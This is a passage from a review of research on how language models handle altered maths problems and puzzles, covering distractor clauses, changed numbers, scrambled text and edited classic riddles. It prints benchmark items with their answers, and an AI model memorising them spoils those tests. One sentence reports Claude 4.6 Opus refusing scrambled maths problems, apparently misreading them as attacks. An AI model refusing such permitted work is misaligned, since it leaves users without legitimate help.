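The GSM-NoOp scores can't show whether written steps made the models more or less vulnerable to the extra sentence, because there are no direct answers to compare them with. Qu and Gomes (2026) made that comparison in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. The Apple team never released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes built their own version. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write three irrelevant clauses for each GSM-Symbolic template, then picked one that was plausible enough to distract but didn't change the answer.

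| Model and prompt | No extra clause | Irrelevant clause | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 24.1% | 14.0% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with steps | 95.0% | 78.0% | 18% |
| Gemma 2 9B, direct | 12.5% | 6.2% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with steps | 85.9% | 55.6% | 35% |

Adding the irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by more percentage points when the models wrote out steps, but their accuracy had been much higher to begin with, and the proportional loss was smaller. With the clause present, Llama was still more than five times as accurate with steps as without them. Chain-of-thought prompting therefore helps on the edited questions, but it doesn't restore the accuracy the models had before the clause was added.

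Qu and Gomes also tested whether any added text would lower scores as much as the distractor did. Llama's step-by-step score was 89.8% with a neutral clause containing the same numbers as the distractor, and 94.1% with a neutral clause containing no digits, which was almost the same as with no clause. Most of the drop therefore came from what the distractor seemed to mean.

They then looked for where in Llama the solution goes wrong. By their account, the model's 80 layers handle a problem in four stages, dropping the details of the story, selecting the operations, filling in the numbers and calculating. They took problems that Llama solved with a neutral clause but failed with a distractor, and copied its internal activity on the question from the neutral version into the distractor version. Up to layer 22, copying made the right answer as likely as with the neutral clause, but by layer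 36 it made almost no difference. According to their other tests, the model selects its operations between those layers.

The same layers contain 134 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that tend to steer the model away from the distractor. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures, while doubling the output of a similar number of heads picked at random from other layers corrected 19%. Qu and Gomes take this as evidence of a local fault in planning rather than a general breakdown of reasoning. Their interpretation agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps mainly improve execution. In the kiwi problem, the steps carry out a plan that already includes the subtraction.

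### Pattern matching or a reasonable reading

Mirzadeh and colleagues blame pattern matching. They think a model relates each problem to similar ones from its training and repeats the steps that went with them. The model can match an abstract pattern even when the story is new, so it does more than copy text. But school problems rarely include information that the solver doesn't need, and a remark that some of the fruit is different often leads to a subtraction. On this view, the model turns the remark into a subtraction without working out whether a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi. The researchers also noticed that models tended to turn mentions of a discount into multiplication, whatever the context.

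The failed repairs support this view more strongly than the overall drop in accuracy does. A model that has just seen the same problem solved eight times would have no reason to subtract anything if it followed the method shown. One published mistake is also very hard to defend. Liam buys, at current prices, 24 erasers at $6.75 each, 10 notebooks at $11 each and a pack of paper at $19. The problem asks how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

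Other GSM-NoOp problems are more ambiguous. In one, loaves cost $9 and muffins $3, and the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving bread away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. The word "if" makes the donation look like a condition of the question, and a person might well assume that the questioner wanted the cost of what remained. Even the kiwi problem is somewhat ambiguous, because people don't usually mention that five kiwis are small unless it matters.

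*ChatGPT's Name Bias and Apple's Findings on AI's Lack of Reasoning* recounts a researcher's argument that the models were behaving as they had been trained to. People solving maths problems usually know what sort of exercise they are doing, and the researcher suggested that telling the model it was sitting a maths exam might reduce the drop. The nearest test of that idea is the 2023 instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which recovered at most a quarter of the loss. Misunderstanding what the questioner wanted therefore probably did not account for the whole drop in those early models. Newer models follow instructions much better, so the same instruction might help them more.

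Ambiguity also explains the 2023 results less well, because Shi and colleagues had checked for it. They confirmed by hand that their added sentences left the answers unchanged, and they fixed questions that had become unclear. One problem asked how many cherry saplings "she" had left, meaning Kim. After they added a sentence about potatoes that Kim's mother had planted, "she" could have meant either woman, so they changed the word to "Kim". Nobody outside the Apple team can check GSM-NoOp this way, because only a few of its problems are public.

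### Filtering out the ambiguous sentences

A re-run in March 2026 aimed to measure how much of the drop comes from ambiguity. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, using the original style of prompt with eight worked examples. Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant statement for each problem, guided by the published GSM-NoOp examples, and 945 of the results were usable. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited the statements, labelling each one irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

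On the unfiltered problems, accuracy fell by about as much as it had in 2024. On those that passed the audit, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the original test had penalized the models for sensible guesses about statements that might have mattered.

Some of the rejected statements clearly did not belong in the test. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which changes the score. One statement that passed was that four of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, which does not affect the number of children.

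The two auditors, both capable models, often disagreed about which statements were irrelevant, so that label is far from objective. GPT-5.5 kept 117 of the 945 statements (12%), while Opus kept 36%. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop vanished under either auditor's selection, so the result does not depend on choosing the stricter one.

The null result on 117 questions has a sampling error of about 4 points in either direction if a model gets about 95% of them right, and probably more, since several questions may share a template. For the roughly 340 questions Opus selected, the error is a little over 2 points. Either set is big enough to show that nothing like GPT-4o's original 32-point drop occurs with the statements that survived, but a loss of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

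A bigger worry is that the audit may have removed the hardest distractors along with the unclear ones. The AI auditor rejected the statement that "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each" because it gives a second possible weight. But if the problem is about this season's bags, last season's weight is as irrelevant as last year's prices were in the Liam problem. An AI auditor may well call a statement ambiguous because statements like it mislead AI models, and removing the statements it flags would make the test easier as well as fairer.

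Qu and Gomes instead chose clauses that were tempting, and Llama 3.3 70B still lost 17 points. The two results don't contradict each other, since the models also differed, but the choice of distractors probably explains part of the gap. Yang and colleagues avoided much of the problem by generating their questions from graphs that show how the quantities depend on one another. The graph determines which quantities the answer needs, regardless of what a reader thinks the questioner meant. The distractors still affected both the steps their models took to reach an answer and the models' arithmetic.

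Later results suggest that the weakness now depends a good deal on the model. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the 100 GSM8K questions on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Automatic checks found that 605 edited questions kept their original meaning. The scores give more weight to questions whose text changed the most.

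| Model | Original questions | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

The irrelevant sentence badly affected only GPT-4o-mini. Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model that did much worse on the original questions, was just as accurate with the sentence added, so resistance to distractors doesn't simply rise with general ability. GPT-4o-mini was misled even though it wrote out its solutions step by step. The two strongest models returned only a final answer, but both are reasoning models that can work through a problem without showing the steps, so their scores are no evidence that direct answers are safer.

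## Maths problems with changed numbers or changed conditions

Unlike adding an irrelevant sentence, changing a problem's numbers or conditions changes the right answer. New numbers often lower accuracy only a little, as with GSM-Symbolic, but accuracy drops much further when a changed condition makes the familiar method fail. On one two-sentence riddle, however, changing just the numbers took GPT-4 from almost always right to almost always wrong.

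### The Alice problem

Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The tempting answer is 6, but Alice's brother has the same six sisters as she does, plus Alice herself, which makes 7. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, the answer is always M + 1, and N doesn't matter. (This assumes that all the siblings have the same parents.)

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues first released this problem in 2024. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), they tested dozens of models on four versions of it, giving each model each version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. Each result comes from 60 attempts, so the standard error is at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points, and the gap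 is too wide to be due to chance.

GPT-4o averaged 58.9% correct over the four versions, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. The other first-round models without built-in reasoning scored below 40%, and some, such as Cohere's Command R+, never answered correctly.

The versions differ in word order as well as numbers. Two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first, which may explain some of the variation in scores. Word order can't explain all of it, because scores also varied on a harder version about two circles of colleagues, where only one number changes. The reasoning model o1-preview ranged from under 60% to over 80% on that version.

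To check whether the models lacked some basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and asked easier questions about the same family:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had failed the original problem did well on all three. The question about girls is especially informative because it has the same answer as the original and also requires counting Alice. The models could evidently count her when the question was about the whole family, but they missed that she is one of her brother's sisters.

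### Prompts that asked for thinking

Nezhurina and colleagues used three main prompts. In the standard prompt, they asked the model to solve the problem and give the answer in a set format, which left it free to write out steps. In the thinking prompt, they asked it to "think carefully and double check the path to the correct solution" first. Only in the restricted prompt did they ask for a direct answer, with no other text allowed.

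The thinking prompt gave higher average accuracy than the standard one, and adding "step by step" to it made no further difference. With the restricted prompt, average accuracy followed much the same pattern across models, but the stronger models were less consistent from one version to another. None of the prompts removed the large gaps between versions. This would make sense if written steps mainly help with execution, because the only calculation here is adding 1.

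On the versions that were hard for models, the most common answer was M, the number of sisters Alice has, so taking the most common of many answers would repeat the mistake. That method had worked well for Codex on problems with irrelevant sentences, where the errors varied more.

The wrong answers often came with persuasive explanations and a confident tone. Some of the weakest models reached the right number through several mistakes that cancelled out. Nezhurina and colleagues found these cases by reading the responses and marked them as wrong.

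### Newer models and the Alice problem

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after the Alice problem became public, and solved all four versions almost every time. It did equally well with Bob in place of Alice. But its accuracy fell sharply on a close relative of the problem that was not yet public: Bob is Alice's brother, she has 3 sisters and he has 6 brothers, so how many brothers does she have? (Again 7, because Bob counts too.)

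Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data. To show that a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but stayed poor on the one about Alice and Bob. This makes a leak plausible but doesn't prove that one happened. The few weeks between the two releases also left little time for it.

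The researchers therefore used newer problems for reasoning models. One replaces the siblings with friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. This also removes any doubt about half-siblings. The table compares accuracy on this problem with accuracy on MATH-500, the set of competition problems. The "distilled" models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

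| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Training a model to reason at length helped far more than prompting it to think. Across three of the newer problems, the largest models without such training averaged well below 20%, while most reasoning models with around 32 billion parameters averaged 30 to 60%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged over 70%, and their scores varied much less between versions of a problem.

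Success on hard mathematics was a poor predictor of success on this riddle. The model in the last row almost never solved it, although a smaller model distilled from R1 sometimes did. All these problems are variations on one idea, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their test lacks variety. It shows that changing the numbers can make a model much less accurate, but not how often this happens.

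### MATH-Perturb: small edits that defeat the method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of edit. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and edited each one twice. After a simple edit, usually to the numbers, the original method still works. A hard edit changes the wording as little as possible but makes the problem require a more difficult method. Both edits change the answer, and a second person checked every new solution.

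In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three were in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of those groups are consecutive, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the probability is

10 / 120 = 1/12

A simple edit might seat twelve people instead (this one is invented). The same method then gives 12/220, or 3/55.

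The hard edit has the three people present in a specific order. It asks for the probability that the first and second presenters sat next to each other and that the second and third did too. Order now matters, so there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible choices. The second presenter has to be in the middle, which allows 10 positions, and the two neighbours can present first and third in either order. That makes 20 successful choices:

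20 / 720 = 1/36

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that all three people must be sitting consecutively, but then treated this as the whole condition and answered 1/12. It solved the problem in half of its 20 attempts, and 30% of its wrong answers came from this mistake.

A model can also get all the mathematics right and still answer the old question. One original problem asks for every integer n that satisfies

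⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5, since 25/4 rounds down to 6, 5/2 rounds down to 2, and 6 − 2² = 2. The hard edit replaces 4 with 9 and 2 with 3 in the denominators, and asks only for the smallest n. The new equation has two solutions, 10 and 13, so the answer is 10. OpenAI's o1-mini found both solutions and gave both as its answer. It failed in a quarter of 20 attempts, each time in this way.

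### How much of the drop is recall

The researchers used chain-of-thought prompting without worked examples for all 18 models. They did not let the models run code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
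| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Simple edits hardly affected the reasoning models' scores, but hard edits lowered them by about 15 points. GPT-4o, Claude and Llama lost over 25 points on the hard edits. These drops overstate how often models reused a familiar method, because the hard edits were meant to make the problems harder.

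Huang and colleagues got a better estimate of recall errors by reading wrong answers to hard edits that a model failed even though it had solved the original problem or the simple edit. Based on an inspection of 20 errors, they attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. o1-mini made this kind of error on 56 of the 279 problems. If the 40% rate holds for all 56, recall errors account for about 22 problems, or 8% of the set, which is roughly half of the 15.8-point drop from the original problems.

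For most models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers to hard edits matched the original problem's answer, and the responses almost never repeated the original solution word for word. In the round-table problem, for example, Claude wrote new reasoning that mentioned the presenters' order but later failed to account for it. Checking the steps for copied text would not have caught the mistake.

Because every score comes from chain-of-thought prompting, MATH-Perturb can't show whether direct answers would have suffered more or less from the edits.

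### Showing the model the original solution

A solved example that closely resembles the problem might help a model or lead it to use the wrong method. Huang and colleagues tested this by putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the edited problem. In the table, accuracy without the example is to the left of each arrow, and accuracy with it is to the right. The last two columns count hard edits that a model solved only with the example or only without it.

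| Model | Simple edit | Hard edit | Solved only with example | Solved only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4% → 83.2% | 38.7% → 49.5% | 57 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% → 77.1% | 39.4% → 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| o1-mini | 95.0% → 95.0% | 78.5% → 78.5% | 24 | 24 |

The example helped Claude and GPT-4o a great deal when its method still worked on the changed problem, and less when it didn't. Huang and colleagues think the example taught the models useful mathematics but also misled them, so the two effects partly cancelled out. They warn that such examples can hurt performance.

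The example rarely lowered overall accuracy on hard edits, so the totals don't support that warning for most models. Accuracy was also higher with the example than with a random solved problem on the same topic, where Claude scored 40.9% and o1-mini 76.0%. Some of the changes in the last two columns are probably due to chance. Claude solved the round-table problem in only half of its attempts under identical conditions, so running the test twice with no example would also have produced some gains and losses.

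### The same problems in scrambled text

By 2026 the strongest models could cope with quite severe changes to how a problem looks. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, and changed the text in 13 reversible ways while keeping the numbers, conditions and answers. Some changes reversed the word order or mixed in the words of a second problem, and others arranged the text in a grid to be read in a zigzag. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and, except for one change that needed no decoding, explained how to recover the original.

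Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, both open-weight reasoning models. Claude 4.6 Opus fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

The conclusion that the open-weight models' reasoning is too closely fitted to ordinary text seems too strong. A model has to decode the problem before it can reason about it, and language models handle text in chunks that make single letters hard to track. All the models coped fairly well with changes that only swapped words or padded them out. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from the decoding.

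Writing more didn't help the models that failed to decode the text. When the problem was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B produced an average of 27,000 tokens and answered no problems correctly.

In a second experiment, which involved no decoding, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when they had to solve others first. In the models whose internal activity the researchers could examine, 10 to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. The researchers argue that a model's own written reasoning can interfere with what it does next.

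### Robust and spurious answers

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test whether anyone can predict if a model that solves an olympiad-level maths problem will still solve a reworded version. Mathematicians write each solution as a short program that takes the problem's numbers as inputs. For a triangle problem, the inputs are the side lengths, with limits on which lengths make sense. The program can then calculate the right answer for any number of new versions. According to the organisers, such versions can mislead GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro as well as open-weight models.

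Competitors have to label a model's correct answer to a problem as robust or spurious. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break*, describe how the organisers assign the true labels. A problem counts only if the model solves the original every time, so its accuracy a₀ is 1. The organisers then measure its accuracy a on each type of rewrite and take the largest drop:

Δ = max (a₀ − a)

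The answer is robust if Δ, the largest drop in accuracy across the types of changed problem, is at most 0.10, and spurious if Δ is at least 0.25. It gets no label if Δ is in between. Suppose a model solves all the rephrased versions, 95% of those with new names and 60% of those with a distractor. Δ is then 0.40, so the answer is spurious despite the good results on the other two types.

The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website describes the task as finding out which AI "truly understands the problem" and which is faking it. In practice, the labels depend heavily on one type of rewrite, which adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that no solution exists. In a sample of olympiad problems, this type produced the decisive drop in 43% of cases, compared with 10% or fewer for surface changes. Only seven problems qualified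 for that analysis, so the percentages are rough.

Ishraq and colleagues tested two of the competition's small models on other problems with contradictions added. None of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B's 274 responses pointed out the contradiction, and 44% gave the answer to the original problem. The model may have memorised that answer or worked it out without using the new premise. Qwen3.5-4B reached its 16,000-token limit in 79% of its responses.

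In a further test, with twice the allowance and a prompt that allowed "no solution" as an answer, Qwen did identify some contradictions. It did so in 23% of responses to the fifth of the problems whose wording was most predictable to it, and in 39% for the least predictable fifth. That fits the idea that a model checks familiar-looking problems less carefully. But the link was weaker among problems of similar length, and no longer statistically significant.

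The competition data also include OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at three reasoning settings. The table gives the number of robust answers out of all labelled answers, both in the published data and in the hidden set the organisers used for scoring.

| Reasoning effort | Published data | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Medium | 10 of 15 | 2 of 3 |
| High | 13 of 15 | 2 of 3 |

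In the published data, the share of robust answers is highest at high effort but no higher at medium than at low, and the counts are far too small to establish a trend. The settings also cover different problems, because a problem can get a label at a given setting only if the model always solves it at that setting. The other four models that Ishraq and colleagues studied have 4 to 8 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how often frontier models overlook a contradiction.

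## Famous puzzles edited until they are easy

When researchers edit a famous puzzle until its answer is obvious, added difficulty can't explain a wrong answer. If a model solves the hard original but fails the easy version, it has probably given the original's solution from memory. Strong models often made this mistake in 2024 and 2025, and some leading models of 2026 still made it when they had to answer briefly.

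### The chameleon puzzle

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become one colour, as remainders after division by 3 show. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Subtracting 1 and adding 2 change a remainder in the same way because the results are 3 apart, so remainders that differ at the start always will. The counts 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the counts would be 45, 0 and 0, and every remainder would be 0, so no series of meetings can lead there.

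In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed the 13 in the chameleon puzzle to 15, so there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. Each purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one. These 15 meetings turn 30 chameleons maroon, and with the original 17, all 47 are maroon.

OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it didn't mention pairing off. Instead it looked for a quantity that never changes, as in the proof for the original puzzle, and chose

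S = P + 2Y (mod 3)

where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons and "mod 3" means keeping only the remainder. At the start S is 0, since 15 + 30 = 45. If all 47 chameleons were purple S would be 2, if they were yellow it would be 1, and if they were maroon it would be 0. Only maroon matches, so o1 concluded that they can all turn maroon.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A quantity that never changes can rule an outcome out, but it can't show that the outcome is reachable. Three purple chameleons alone on an island have the same S as three maroon ones, yet they will stay purple for ever because they have nobody of another colour to meet. In effect, o1 found that the old proof of impossibility no longer worked and took this as proof of possibility. (Whether it really reached its answer this way is a question of faithfulness.)

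Gemini 1.5 Pro also began with remainders but answered no. It gave the final group of 47 chameleons a remainder of 1 instead of 2, and so ruled out the only possible outcome.

### Ninety-seven easy versions

The chameleons come from Unpuzzles, a set of 97 well-known puzzles that Malek and colleagues paired with easy versions. In another original puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on, which leaves 10 open. Gemini answered 10 to both versions, but in the easy one only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open.

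Four people marked the answers by hand. They also counted solutions to the easy versions that contained errors or unnecessary steps from the original puzzle. They left out o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

| Model | Originals right | Easy versions right | Easy-version solutions with recalled material | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 of 97 | 73 |
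| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 of 97 | 63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 of 97 | 37 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 of 97 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | Not counted | Not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 of 97 | 30 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | Not counted | Not counted |

(The paper's text gives gaps of 9.1 points for o3 and 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its table gives 13.4 and 61.9.)

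Most of the failures look like recall errors. Of o1's 39 wrong answers to the easy versions, 32 contained recalled material, and 22 of those were almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. For each of the eight models the annotators checked, between 73% and 91% of wrong answers contained recalled material.

One of the near-copies given to o1 was based on the Linda problem, a classic of psychology. The original describes Linda, a young woman with a history of political activism, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second, although two things together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The easy version gives away the answer by stating that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 still explained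 the fallacy from the original problem, wrote out the original options and chose the bank teller.

These scores don't measure how often an easy edit fools a model in general. The instructions for making Unpuzzles were to check that large models still got the edited puzzle wrong and to edit it again if they got it right, so the set contains puzzles that somebody had already seen a model fail.

### The same easy puzzles retold

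To test how much the familiar wording contributed to the errors, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the easy puzzles into new settings while keeping their logic. In one of them, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. As before, the two equal groups can pair off.

| Model | Originals | Easy versions | Easy versions retold |
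|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this test did better on the retold puzzles. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost. But o1 regained only 9 of 27, so the familiar wording explains at most about a third of its gap.

Memory could still account for some of the rest, because retelling a puzzle changes its words but not its structure. A model might recognise the chameleon puzzle when it is retold with football fans, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld when all its names were random strings. The model o1 might also overcomplicate easy questions whether or not it has seen similar ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

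The way the researchers chose the retold puzzles also makes the wording look more important than it was. They had o1 or a Gemini model write each one and kept it only if the same model then solved it, whereas they had picked the easy versions partly because models failed them. Given this selection, o1's 59% on the retold set looks rather poor.

On this subset o3 shows no gap, but that result is hard to reconcile with the full table, where o3 solved 85 of the 97 originals. Even if it solved all 33 puzzles outside the subset, it must have solved at least 52 of the 64 inside it, or 81%, but its score in the subset table is 73%. The two sets of scores must come from different runs or different marking, so the lack of a gap isn't good evidence that o3 had stopped making recall errors.

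### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models make these errors too. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so the days need no explanation.

Nine models answered every question ten times, averaging 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. A hundred people, who each answered six questions, averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the edited versions. Unexpected answers counted as correct if they made sense, such as a horse called Sunday leaving on a Monday. Of the models' remaining errors on the edited riddles, 90.8% came from the models looking for a trick.

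The researchers also measured how well each model remembered each riddle by giving it the first 40% of the words and asking it to continue. For each standard deviation of better recall, the odds of a right answer rose by 43% on the original riddle and fell by 24% on the edited version. This links the errors to memory of particular riddles more directly than the retold puzzles did.

A model that remembers a riddle can still answer the edited version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, but Opus got 34.6% of the edited versions right and Gemini got 86.0%. GPT-5.4 got 43.3% of the edited versions right.

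Fascendini and colleagues prompted the models for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so the results provide little evidence about whether written steps would have helped. They report that no model used an extended reasoning mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. If Gemini reasons by default, that might explain why it did so well.

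### Memorising and learning to reason together

Outsiders can only guess which puzzles were in a commercial model's training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, avoided this problem by generating thousands of puzzles and fine-tuning models on them. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out which islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

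In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. If Oliver is telling the truth, Jacob is a knave and his statement is false, as a knave's should be. If Oliver is lying, Jacob can't be a knight, because his statement would be false, or a knave, because it would be true. So Oliver is the knight and Jacob the knave. Changing one word, so that Oliver calls Jacob a knight, makes both knights.

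Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score as

memorisation = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a small edit of this kind. A model gets a high score if it solves many puzzles but fails once they change slightly.

Fine-tuning raised this score a lot. On training puzzles with eight islanders it reached about 0.5, meaning that for about half of the puzzles, the model solved the original but failed the edited version. Accuracy on new puzzles also rose, even on puzzles with more or fewer islanders than those in training.

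The two can rise together because the model solves more puzzles overall. Suppose it first solves 20 of 100 training puzzles and fails 15 of those after an edit. Later it solves 95 and fails 45 after an edit. The memorisation score goes up from 0.15 to 0.45, but the share of solved puzzles that don't survive an edit goes down from 75% to 47%. (These numbers are invented, but the measured trends ran the same way.)

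Some of the learning was general. When the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles and their answers, with no reasoning shown, its accuracy on new puzzles of that size rose from almost 0% to 52%. A recall error on an edited puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a model can't reason about that kind of puzzle. The model may have a workable method but use a memorised answer instead.

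The fine-tuned models had the most trouble with puzzles that redefined the terms. They got almost nothing right when told that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and disregard the new definition. Fine-tuning had probably strengthened that association, since knights were honest in every training puzzle.

Chain-of-thought prompting made little difference to five open-weight models that had no such fine-tuning. But the comparison is weak, because the models could still write out steps when given the direct prompt.

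### Warnings and built-in reasoning

A prompt might get a model to use a working method it already has. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, each with a different answer from the original. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, five open-weight models solved between 22.1% (Mistral) and 49.7% (Qwen) of them.

The researchers then tried a longer prompt that instructed the models to read the problem twice, work step by step and verify the answer, without using memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the question didn't state. Accuracy rose for every model, by between 4.7 points (Llama) and 10.1 points (InternLM). Qwen remained the most accurate, at 56.4%. Both prompts included a request for written steps, so the improvement came from the extra instructions. The researchers had refined those instructions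 on benchmark problems, so the gain might be smaller on new puzzles.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compared "thinking" models with "non-thinking" ones. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variants and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. They attribute the difference to chain of thought, but the two models were trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, let alone of a prompt. Their Claude comparison has the same limitation. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, and missed 25 that the older model solved.

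A fairer test is to switch built-in reasoning on and off in the same model. Jang, Kim and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), using 80 easy versions of ten classic puzzles. They told the models to reason step by step in both conditions, so "off" in the table means ordinary chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Built-in reasoning off | Built-in reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
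| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Three of the four models did much worse with built-in reasoning on. Gemini did equally well either way, so training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily cause this drop. There were only ten underlying puzzles, so a few that Qwen and Claude happen to have memorized could account for much of the difference.

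### How a recall error survives written steps

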